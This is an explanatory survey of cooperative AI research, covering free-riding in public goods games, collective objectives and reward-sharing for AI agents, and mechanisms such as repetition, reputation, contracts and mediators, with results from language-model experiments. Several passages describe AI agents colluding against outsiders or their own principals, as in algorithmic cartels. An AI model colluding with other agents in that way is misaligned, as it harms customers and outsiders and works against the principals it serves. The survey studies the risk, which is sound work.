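# Collective Objectives for AI Agents: Free-Riding, Collusion and the Cooperative AI Research Agenda

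## Free-riding, collusion and what a collective objective is

Cooperative AI research studies how AI agents can reach outcomes that leave them, and the people they act for, better off than if each agent had acted independently. An agent here means an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In recent work it is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and one proposal is to have each of them pursue the good of its group, or of the whole system, instead of its own payoff. This is appealing because self-interested agents often miss much of what they could gain together. The worry is that agents that cooperate within a group can also work together against people or agents outside it.

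Most of the argument uses the vocabulary of game theory. A game specifies the agents, the actions open to each, and each agent's payoff under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how well the agent, or its principal, does. A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. A set of strategies, one per agent, is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) when no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. A group can therefore be stuck in an equilibrium that every member dislikes.

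*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out the field's agenda, sorts games by how far the agents' payoffs move together. At one extreme, whatever helps one agent helps them all. The simplest case is a common-payoff game, where every agent receives the same payoff. At the other extreme, one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. Most games lie in between, including the social dilemma, in which each agent does best by not contributing, yet all do better if all contribute than if none do.

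### A game with four agents

Take four agents with 10 units each. Each decides how many units to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the four then split it equally, whoever put in what. Economists call this a public goods game. If an agent contributes c units and the four together contribute C, that agent ends with

10 − c + 0.4 × C

since a quarter of 1.6 is 0.4. If everyone keeps everything, each ends with 10. If everyone gives everything, the pool of 40 grows to 64 and each ends with 16. All four would rather have 16.

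But an agent gets 1 from a unit it keeps and only 0.4 from a unit it contributes to the pool. The group as a whole gets 1.6 from a contributed unit, so contributing it leaves the agent 0.6 worse off and the group 0.6 better off, whatever the other three agents do. Contributing is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some alternative gives the agent a higher payoff under every combination of the others' choices. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for every agent to keep everything.

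| Agents giving all 10 units | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

An agent that switches from giving to keeping gains 6, however many of the others give. Its payoff rises from 16 to 22 if the other three give, and from 4 to 10 if none of them do. Each of the others loses 4.

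The dilemma doesn't depend on the exact figure of 1.6. With n agents and a multiplier m, each contributed unit returns m/n to its giver and m to the group, so there is a dilemma whenever m lies between 1 and n. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a version with ten language model agents and a multiplier of 5. Each token contributed returns half a token to its owner and five to the group, so keeping it is still the selfish choice.

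Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, had groups of four play by these rules with 20 points each, 62 groups over the internet and 18 in university laboratories. Players contributed at first rather than giving nothing, but their contributions fell over ten periods. In ten further periods, players could give up one point to take three from someone else, and this helped cooperation emerge and last.

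Language models instructed to be selfish reach zero contributions faster. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. In games played once, the newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always chose the selfish action. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, and even it withheld its contribution in roughly 80% of its public goods decisions. Because the models chose the action that served the goal in the prompt, the result is some evidence of competence but very little evidence about what they would do with a different goal.

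An agent's reasoning for free-riding can also be mistaken. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) quotes a language model agent in a game with the same 1.6 multiplier and no penalties. The agent gives nothing because it thinks the others are unlikely to contribute, so contributing would "reduce my individual payoff without significantly increasing the group's earnings". It is right that contributing would lower its own payoff, but it underestimates the benefit to the group, since a token in the pool is worth 1.6 to the group whether or not anyone else gives.

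### From individual to collective objectives

All the agents so far have had an individual objective, meaning a goal that counts only the agent's own payoff or task. A collective objective counts the payoffs of a stated group. In the simplest version every agent tries to maximise the group's total, which in the four-agent game is 40 + 0.6 × C. Each unit contributed now adds 0.6 to the number that every agent is trying to raise. Full contribution is the best choice for each of them, and the social dilemma has turned into a common-payoff game although the rules are exactly as before. (The agents needn't care about each other quite as much as about themselves for this to work; a partial weight on the others is enough.)

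It helps to distinguish an agent's payoff, which is what it or its principal receives, from its objective, which is what it pursues. Game theorists usually define payoffs to include everything an agent cares about, an assumption Tewolde and colleagues make explicitly. Under that definition, agents who care about the group were never in a dilemma, so a strict game theorist might object that giving agents a collective objective replaces the dilemma instead of solving it. The objection is fair, but it is mostly about how "payoff" is defined.

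The phrase "the same objective" is ambiguous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes symmetric objectives from identical ones. Two agents who each want the only available prize have symmetric objectives, which makes them rivals, while teammates who can only win the prize together have identical objectives. Identical objectives are rare among people, since even players on a winning side may care who scored, but developers can produce them much more easily in AI agents.

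### Where the group ends

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while contributing less than one's share. The agent that ends with 22 units while the other three end with 12 is free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this act from the incentive behind it. When all four agents keep everything, the incentive has done as much harm as it can, but nobody is free-riding because there is no shared pool to benefit from.

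Whether a situation counts as a free-rider problem also depends on whose payoffs one looks at. The encyclopedia's example is climate change. It is a free-rider problem between nations, because nations persist over time and all of them end up worse off than if all had cut emissions. It may not be one among the people alive at any one moment, because those who emit most can end up better off by leaving the harm to later generations.

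Collusion depends on the boundary in the same way. It has no universal definition, as Hammond and colleagues note, though the word usually refers to secret cooperation at someone else's expense. For AI agents, it is more useful to define collusion more broadly, as coordination that benefits the agents, or serves their shared aim, against the interests of outsiders or principals. An outsider is anyone affected by a group's actions whose interests the group's objective leaves out. This definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, because it is hard to say what a simple pricing algorithm intends, and two programs may coordinate without anything a court would recognise as an agreement.

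A cartel shows why the boundary of the group matters. When several firms agree to keep their prices high, they are playing a public goods game among themselves. The high price is the shared benefit, each firm contributes by giving up sales it could win with a discount, and a firm that quietly undercuts the others is the free-rider. Keeping to the agreement is cooperation when judged by the firms' joint profit. Customers would call it collusion, and they benefit when a firm undercuts the others.

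The four-agent game shows the same thing if we add an outsider who has no say and loses 1 unit, perhaps through pollution, for every unit contributed to the pool. Full contribution earns the four agents 24 units more than keeping everything, but the outsider loses 40. If the objective is the four agents' total payoff, they should therefore contribute everything, but if it also includes the outsider's payoff, they should contribute nothing. If the outsider lost only half a unit per unit contributed, full contribution would leave the outsider 20 units worse off but the five together 4 units better off, so it would be the best choice under either objective. Counting everyone affected thus protects outsiders better than counting only the group, but the total can still rise while someone included in it loses.

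This is a common case. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a third player in a game will typically give some pair an opportunity to cooperate, "if only against the third player". Societies forbid many kinds of cooperation that benefit everyone involved, in order to protect people outside the arrangement. For example, students may not share answers in an exam, and journal reviewers may not take payment from authors for a favorable report.

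### Where the agenda came from

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote their paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. They thought machine learning researchers had focused too much on two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. They proposed a field that would help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

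The founding paper also took the agents' basic preferences as given. Getting an agent to want what its principal wants is a task for alignment research, a "vertical" problem in the paper's terms, while cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between several principals whose preferences all count. Giving agents a collective objective fits this division a little awkwardly, since it changes the preferences that the paper took as given. The field has since partly accommodated the idea. The introductory course in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?* distinguishes cooperative capabilities, what an agent is able to do, from cooperative dispositions, what it is inclined to do.

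The agenda included the danger to outsiders from the beginning. In response, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and broadly distributed gains in the ability to cooperate tend, on balance, to make people better off. They argue that those who cooperate gain by definition, while harm to others is a second-order effect. They also argue that skills of threat and deception largely cancel out when everybody has them, and that in biology and history, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. The hypothesis depends heavily on the gains being broadly distributed. If four sellers get better at cooperating and their thousands of customers don't, the harm to the customers could easily outweigh the sellers' gain. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when that happens.

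In May 2021 a commentary in the journal *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity set up with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation's first technical report, a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, shifted the focus from the skills agents need to how groups of them fail. It sorts the failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

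Agents with the same goal can still fail through miscoordination. In one experiment in the report, two GPT-3.5 models shared the goal of clearing a path for an ambulance. The researchers had trained one on American driving conventions, where cars pull to the right, and the other on Indian ones, where they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

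Conflict is the failure that arises among agents with different goals. The report uses the word broadly for any outcome in which some agent could have done better without another doing worse, so four agents that keep their 10 units are in conflict even if none is hostile. In a test by Piatti and colleagues, for example, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a polluted environment, and even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of current systems.

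Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and markets are the standard case. Hammond and colleagues add that agents can collude without ever having been rivals, if they share the wrong objective from the start.

Under this classification, a collective objective is a remedy for conflict. It does not directly address miscoordination, and it does not solve credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's actions added to a shared result. Its effect on collusion depends on whose payoffs it includes.

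That question is easiest to put off when all the agents belong to one principal. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals issued by the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners in June 2026, says this is true of most groups today, but that agents deployed by different principals are starting to meet on shared digital infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in funding for the call and predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another. When agents answer to different principals, "the group" has no obvious meaning, so somebody has to choose one.

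### Three positions

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before AI agents existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two solutions to free-riding. The "internal" solution, suggested by Plato's Socrates, changes what people take their own good to be. In Thomas Hobbes's "external" solution, a sovereign punishes defectors enough that complying is in people's own interest. Two positions on AI agents follow this split, and a third comes from concern for outsiders.

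Supporters of shared objectives want each agent to pursue the good of its group, or of everyone affected, so that it no longer has a reason to free-ride.

Supporters of changing the rules would keep the agents' motives as they are and use measures such as contracts, reputation and penalties so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating.

Supporters of independence want to keep agents from adopting any common goal, because agents that act separately are harder to turn into a coalition against outsiders or their own principals.

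## The case for giving agents their group's objective

The four agents in the public goods game end with 10 units each, though none of them has misread the rules or missed a message. Supporters of shared objectives blame what each agent is trying to maximise and propose changing it. Once an agent is trying to maximise the group's total, nobody has to watch it, keep a record of its past behaviour or threaten it.

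Punishing free-riders is wasteful compared with giving agents their group's objective. In experiments by Arechar and colleagues, players could give up one point to take three from someone else, so the group lost four points each time. Punishment also requires someone to notice who contributed too little. Agents that meet repeatedly can retaliate by withholding cooperation later, but as Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, this only adds good equilibria to a game and leaves the bad ones in place. Changing the agents' objective works even between strangers who meet only once.

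The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave similar advice for human societies in 1984: "teach people to care about the welfare of others" (quoted in Apt and Schäfer, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, 2011). Teaching people this is slow and may not work. The developer of an AI agent has a much more direct way to make it care, because they write its reward function or its instructions.

### How much concern is enough

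The agents don't have to be selfless. Suppose each one tries to maximise

(1 − w) × its own payoff + w × the group's total

The group's total includes the agent's own payoff, so that payoff ends up with a weight of 1, and every other agent's payoff has a weight of w. So w is how much the agent values a unit of payoff for someone else compared with a unit for itself. It is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values everyone equally.

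An agent that contributes one unit in the four-agent game loses 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, which the agent values at 1.2 × w. It therefore contributes when 1.2 × w is at least 0.6, so when w is at least 0.5. With n agents and a multiplier of m, the agent loses 1 − m/n and the others together gain (n − 1) × m/n, so it contributes when

w ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

At the threshold, the agent is indifferent. The other agents' choices don't appear in the formula, so above the threshold contributing is the best action whatever they do, and the agent doesn't need to trust them.

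If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the threshold rises to about 0.58 for ten agents. In a very large group, an agent gets back almost nothing from the unit it contributes, and the others together gain nearly 1.6 units, so the threshold approaches 1/1.6, or 0.625. This helps the proposal because a level of concern that is enough for a hundred agents is very nearly enough for a million. A higher multiplier lowers the threshold a great deal. In the game with ten language model agents and a multiplier of 5, a w of about 0.11 is enough.

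The calculation so far counts only the group. If each agent also gives weight w to the outsider, who loses half a unit for every unit contributed, the net gain to others from a contributed unit falls from 1.2 to 0.7, and the threshold for w rises to about 0.86. If the outsider loses a full unit, the net gain to others is 0.2, and no w up to 1 is enough to make an agent contribute. This is the right result, because contributing would then do more harm than good overall.

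Apt and Schäfer had derived the same threshold in another form. They add a multiple of the group's total to each player's payoff and ask how large the multiple must be before an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium. For the four-agent game the multiple must be at least 1, which corresponds to a w of 0.5. They also show that no finite multiple is enough for some games, including the tragedy of the commons, where agents overuse a shared resource, and two standard models of competing firms. In the commons, when the total harvest is at its best level, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total but clearly benefits the agent that takes it, so an agent that puts any extra weight on its own payoff will take more.

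Partial concern for the group can still bring agents close to the outcome that is best for it. For example, two firms with no costs might each choose how much to produce, facing a price that falls linearly as their total output rises. If each has a w of 0.9, they produce less than 3% more than the amount that maximises their joint profit, though that is also the amount a cartel would choose.

### Building concern into the reward

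In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The simplest way to give such agents a collective objective is a team reward, where every agent receives the group's total or average reward. A mixed reward combines the team reward with the agent's own. Researchers tried many versions on small neural networks before language models became the main subject.

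Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents a weighted mix of their own and their partner's reward. In a Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who forages gets 1 regardless, and a player who hunts alone gets a low payoff, such as −2. Cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the obstacle is doubt about the partner. With these payoffs, a selfish agent hunts only when it thinks the partner is at least 75% likely to join, while an agent that values both players' rewards equally needs only 37.5%. With two players, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, and it could raise that agent's own payoff in the long run, so even a selfish principal might want such an agent. The result weakened in groups of five. In a game where the lowest effort by any player determined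 the outcome, even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

Other researchers made each agent's reward depend partly on how rewards were distributed among the agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, inequity aversion, and applies it to games between unequal agents. An agent loses some reward in proportion to how far others are ahead of it, and some in proportion to how far it is ahead of them.

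In the four-agent game, inequity aversion works differently from a weight on the group's total. A lone free-rider ends with 22 units while the others have 12, a lead of 10. If its aversion subtracts at least 0.6 units for each unit of that lead, it does no better than the 16 it would get by contributing. But when the other three keep everything, an averse agent does too, because contributing would only put it behind. Everyone contributing and everyone keeping are therefore both equilibria, and the group needs enough willing agents to reach the better one. The experiments in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) fit this. Agents that disliked being ahead sustained cooperation if there were enough of them. Small numbers of agents that disliked being behind could also sustain it, but they did so by punishing defectors, so this version relies on policing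 again.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, an idea from psychology called social value orientation. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting them, selfish populations earned 588 on average, populations aiming for equal shares earned 666, and fully altruistic ones earned 1,553. Aiming for equal shares doesn't ensure high rewards, since a group in which nobody has anything is perfectly equal. In a second game, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, the best populations had mostly altruistic agents with a mix of targets. They earned 1,939, compared with 564 for uniformly altruistic populations. The uniformly altruistic populations also divided their rewards very unequally, with a few agents getting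 most of them.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a threshold. The researchers used similar apple and river games with seven agents, started with agents trained to be selfish, and gradually increased the share of each agent's reward that went to the others. In the terms used above, full cooperation appeared at a w between about 0.33 and 0.4 in the apple game and between about 0.4 and 0.5 in the river game. One agent in the river game cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others earned.

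Agents trained at these thresholds did better than those trained on a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier and may keep team members from becoming inactive. In a third game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma, sharing rewards made results slightly worse. In practice, the best w may therefore be just enough to remove the conflict rather than the maximum.

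### Language models

Language models learn a good deal about cooperation from human text, but they can still learn to be selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to maximise their own reward in three two-player games, and the models ended up greedy in all of them.

One of the games also allows a clean comparison of objectives. Two players divide ten coins in each round, and a private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each claims some coins. The best policy is to be honest and let the player who values the coins more take all ten, which earns the players 50 each per round on average. If both always claim everything, they split the coins and average 27.5. Copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, trained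 on individual reward earned exactly 27.5. They told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway. Copies trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9. The game and the training method were the same, so this is about as direct as the evidence for team reward gets, although it covers only two players and one small model. (Game scores also wouldn't reveal side effects such as learned deference to teammates.)

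Newer models can also switch to helping at the threshold where it benefits them, without further training. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can either earn 0.35 from its own question or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a danger in another agent's task. Uncovering the danger produces a team benefit worth 1, and the agent receives a stated share of it. A selfish agent should help once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, so above 45% when the fee is 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would leave it 0.05 worse off, and always helped when it would be 0.05 better off. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 0 of 405 decisions in the first case and 404 of 405 in the second.

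Malenfant varied the agent's payoff, not its concern for others, but a larger share of the team's result enters the calculation the same way a mixed reward would. One exception was Claude Fable 5, which helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping reduced its own payoff, even though it ranked the payoffs correctly every time. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. The model seems to have come with a high w. Yet when two copies played the whole game together under a different scoring rule, Malenfant found that Fable 5 looked for danger to the other in only 56% of episodes when looking was free, and in 6% when it carried a fee of 0.15. A model's concern for others apparently varies from task to task.

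Models also differ in whether they favor their own interests or the group's by default. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that, among an older generation of models, o1-mini and o3-mini defaulted to self-interest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models pursued the collective good even when it left them worse off. Developers can shift these defaults by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices calculated from either a selfish or a moral utility function.

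The easiest method is to write the objective into the prompt. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) conditions models on profiles of how much weight human subjects gave to others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues used single words, asking models for strategies that were, for example, "collective" or "prosocial", or "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each model described its strategy and then wrote it as a program. The researchers ran the programs written for a four-player public goods game against every possible sequence of moves by the other players.

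| Model | Contributes with a collective prompt | Contributes with a selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

The prompts clearly work, but an agent that maximised the group's total in each round would always contribute, and the models mostly wrote conditional strategies. Gemini's typical program contributed only if all three others had just done so, while those from Claude and GPT were closer to requiring one other contributor. These conditions aren't necessarily mistakes, because they can serve the group if they push free-riders to contribute. Still, a word like "collective" leaves the model to decide what w is and how to act on it.

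In another game, the group received a benefit once half its members contributed, and further contributions were wasted. Groups did best when only about half the agents had collective prompts. When more did, too many contributed, because anonymous agents can't work out whose turn it is to contribute from a shared goal alone.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of how much agents gain by working together on a real task. In August, the company described setting 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether a flaw was new and valid. For comparison, independent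 agents searched sections of code assigned by the researchers.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), 27 million compared with 6.5 million, but still found more flaws per million tokens, roughly 10 compared with 3. However, about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were confined. Within those directories, the coordinating agents found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable there.

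Much of the advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find, and a single agent with the same freedom might have had some of it too. Better evidence of coordination is that the agents built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods would have found 275 in total.

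The test provides very little evidence about objectives, because all 45 agents had the same instructions and no group received credit only for its own finds. The task also lacked the structure of a social dilemma, as one agent's missed flaw did no damage to another's work. A test of objectives would keep the forum, the code and the token budget the same, but tell agents in some groups to maximise the number of distinct flaws their team finds and agents in other groups to maximise their individual counts. Agents in the second kind of group might hoard promising leads or neglect peer review. If they did not, the forum was responsible for the cooperation and the objective hardly mattered.

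### When other agents don't share the objective

Every threshold so far assumes that the rest of the group shares the agent's concern, or at least that the agent doesn't mind if they don't, but its principal may mind. When Piche and colleagues paired their team-trained agents with greedy ones in the coin game, the team-trained agents earned 17.5 and the greedy ones 50.6. The researchers also trained agents to cooperate with cooperators and punish greedy play. When playing each other, these agents earned 41.6, less than team-trained agents did when playing each other. Against a greedy opponent, they earned 26.2 and limited the opponent to 30.0.

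This matters most when users choose their agents' objectives. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copied another user's model and prompt, more often if that user had earned more. In public goods games with groups of 64, only 11% of users still had collective prompts at the end, and welfare was 4% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of four, 40% of users had collective prompts and welfare was 65% of the way to the best outcome. Willis and colleagues explain that some small groups will by chance consist entirely of collective agents, which do well enough for other users to copy them. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so its results indicate the direction of the effect but aren't a forecast.

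Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between research from an individual's perspective and research from a social planner's. The case for collective objectives is much stronger from the planner's perspective. A company that runs all 45 agents can give them all the same goal and doesn't care which of them gets the credit. If the agents have separate principals, the principals face the original dilemma themselves, since each does best if everyone else's agents pursue the group's goal and its own agent does not.

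One response is to have agents transfer rewards to each other. In the contract that Willis and colleagues proposed in 2023, each agent keeps a share of its future reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The agents stay selfish, but each now has a stake in how the others do. In the four-agent game, contributing becomes the best choice once each agent keeps less than 40% of its reward. This is the same threshold as a w of 0.5, but in a large group agents must give away almost all their reward, because each agent's stake is spread over more partners. With ten agents, each must keep less than 16%, and with a hundred, less than 1.6%.

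Agents can sometimes keep more of their rewards by targeting their payments better. If three agents stand in a circle and each can help only the next, each can keep up to 75% of its reward by paying only the agent whose choice affects it, compared with 60% if it pays both others equally. But the agents need a currency they all value and a way to enforce the contract.

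## The case for changing the rules instead of the motives

Principals who deploy their own agents have good reasons not to want generous ones. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives three examples. An agent with access to someone's money shouldn't give it away without permission, a negotiating agent shouldn't split the difference when it could get a better deal, and a customer service agent shouldn't bend the returns policy for a persistent caller. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first and should cooperate only when both sides gain.

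Supporters of changing the rules therefore accept that agents' objectives will differ. Tewolde and colleagues add a practical reason for leaving those objectives alone: prosocial prompts and fine-tuning work only if users and developers choose to apply them.

### Meeting again

The simplest arrangement is to have the same agents meet repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish agents that meet once will both defect.

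Now suppose that after each round there is a chance p of another. Both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of

3 / (1 − p)

because the game lasts 1 / (1 − p) rounds on average. An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

5 + p / (1 − p)

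Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 × (1 − p) + p, which simplifies to

p ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At this threshold the agents expect to play only two rounds, so the relationship doesn't have to be long. If p is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting only 9.

The same threat works in the four-agent public goods game. Each agent gets 16 per round if all contribute. A free-rider gets 22 once, then 10 per round after the others stop contributing. The threshold for the chance of meeting again is (22 − 16) / (22 − 10), which is also 0.5. With n agents and a multiplier of m, it is (n − m) / (m(n − 1)). The same formula gives the weight an agent must put on the others' payoffs before it contributes, so a high enough chance of meeting again can lead a selfish agent to contribute, as concern for others would lead an unselfish one.

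A selfish agent contributes only because the others would notice and retaliate if it didn't. Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for everybody, even if it was a mistake. Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is the last. They will defect in that round because there is no future cooperation left to protect, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

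In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) set out a research programme on the game theory of advanced AI agents. They don't think repetition is enough to sustain cooperation. They note that some games, such as nuclear war, are played only once. Repetition also makes a vast range of outcomes stable, so the agents still have to settle on a good one. Cooperation can also disappear abruptly. Moon and Conitzer modelled players on a social network who hear about defections from their neighbours, and found that a gradual change in conditions could take the group from full cooperation to none.

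### Reputation

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, retaliation has to come from strangers. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes this as indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. In the simplest version, agents judge each other only by whether they cooperated in the past, so an agent that refuses to help a known free-rider gets a bad reputation itself.

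A rule called standing avoids the problem. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and an agent loses it by defecting against partners who all have good reputations. Defecting against someone with a bad reputation doesn't harm the agent's own. But to apply the rule, an agent needs to know what its partner did, whom the partner did it to, and how those earlier partners had behaved.

### Contracts and mediators

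A contract can make cooperation worthwhile even if the agents never meet again. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector must pay the other 2.5. A lone defector then ends with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator also ends with 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the other does, and when both cooperate, neither pays. Any payment above 2 has this effect, provided someone enforces it.

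A mediator, a third party that announces a plan and offers to act for any agent that delegates its decision, gets a similar result without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator plans to cooperate for both agents if both delegate and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and acting independently earns at most 1. If the other agent doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is the delegating agent's best action anyway. Delegating is never worse than acting independently, but the agents must trust the mediator to follow its plan.

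Wyse and colleagues tested whether language models can write useful contracts for themselves. Two agents crossed a four-by-four board, paying a chip of the matching color for each square. One had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Many routes therefore required the partner's help. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left. The agents could promise to pay for each other's squares later, but they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average.

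In one version, the agents negotiated a contract and a separate model turned it into code that transferred the chips automatically. Average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and a model judged whether it covered each move, both reached the goal in only 46% of games on those boards. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, often explaining that the contract already gave them what they needed.

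Contracts could also be lopsided. In another version, agents negotiated over points instead of squares. On 39% of the boards where one agent could reach the goal alone, only one of the two got points from the other. The experiment used six models from 2025, each playing a copy of itself, so it provides little evidence about bargaining between a strong model and a weak one.

### Four mechanisms compared

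Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in their benchmark, CoopEval. Its four games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one agent chose whether to invest further with another, who chose whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from $2 to $5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

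The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-30B. They played in every combination with instructions to act selfishly, making over 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own interactions, and the other also showed those of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed terms, the agents voted, and the winning proposal went forward. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

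The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games, after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 17% | – |
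| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if the chance of another round is high enough, and reputation also requires the longer record. So the large differences in the table come mostly from how well the models used the mechanisms. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

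The public goods column matters most for free-riding, and contracts did far better there than anything else. Repetition reached 77% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not contribute even in the first round. Retaliation is also less targeted with three players, because an agent that stops contributing punishes the cooperator along with the free-rider.

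Reputation failed more strangely, as the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The longer record that the standing rule requires made things worse. Yet *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which self-interested language models sustained cooperation by reading each other's gossip. Perhaps a message about who behaved badly is easier to use than a list of past moves, but CoopEval didn't test gossip.

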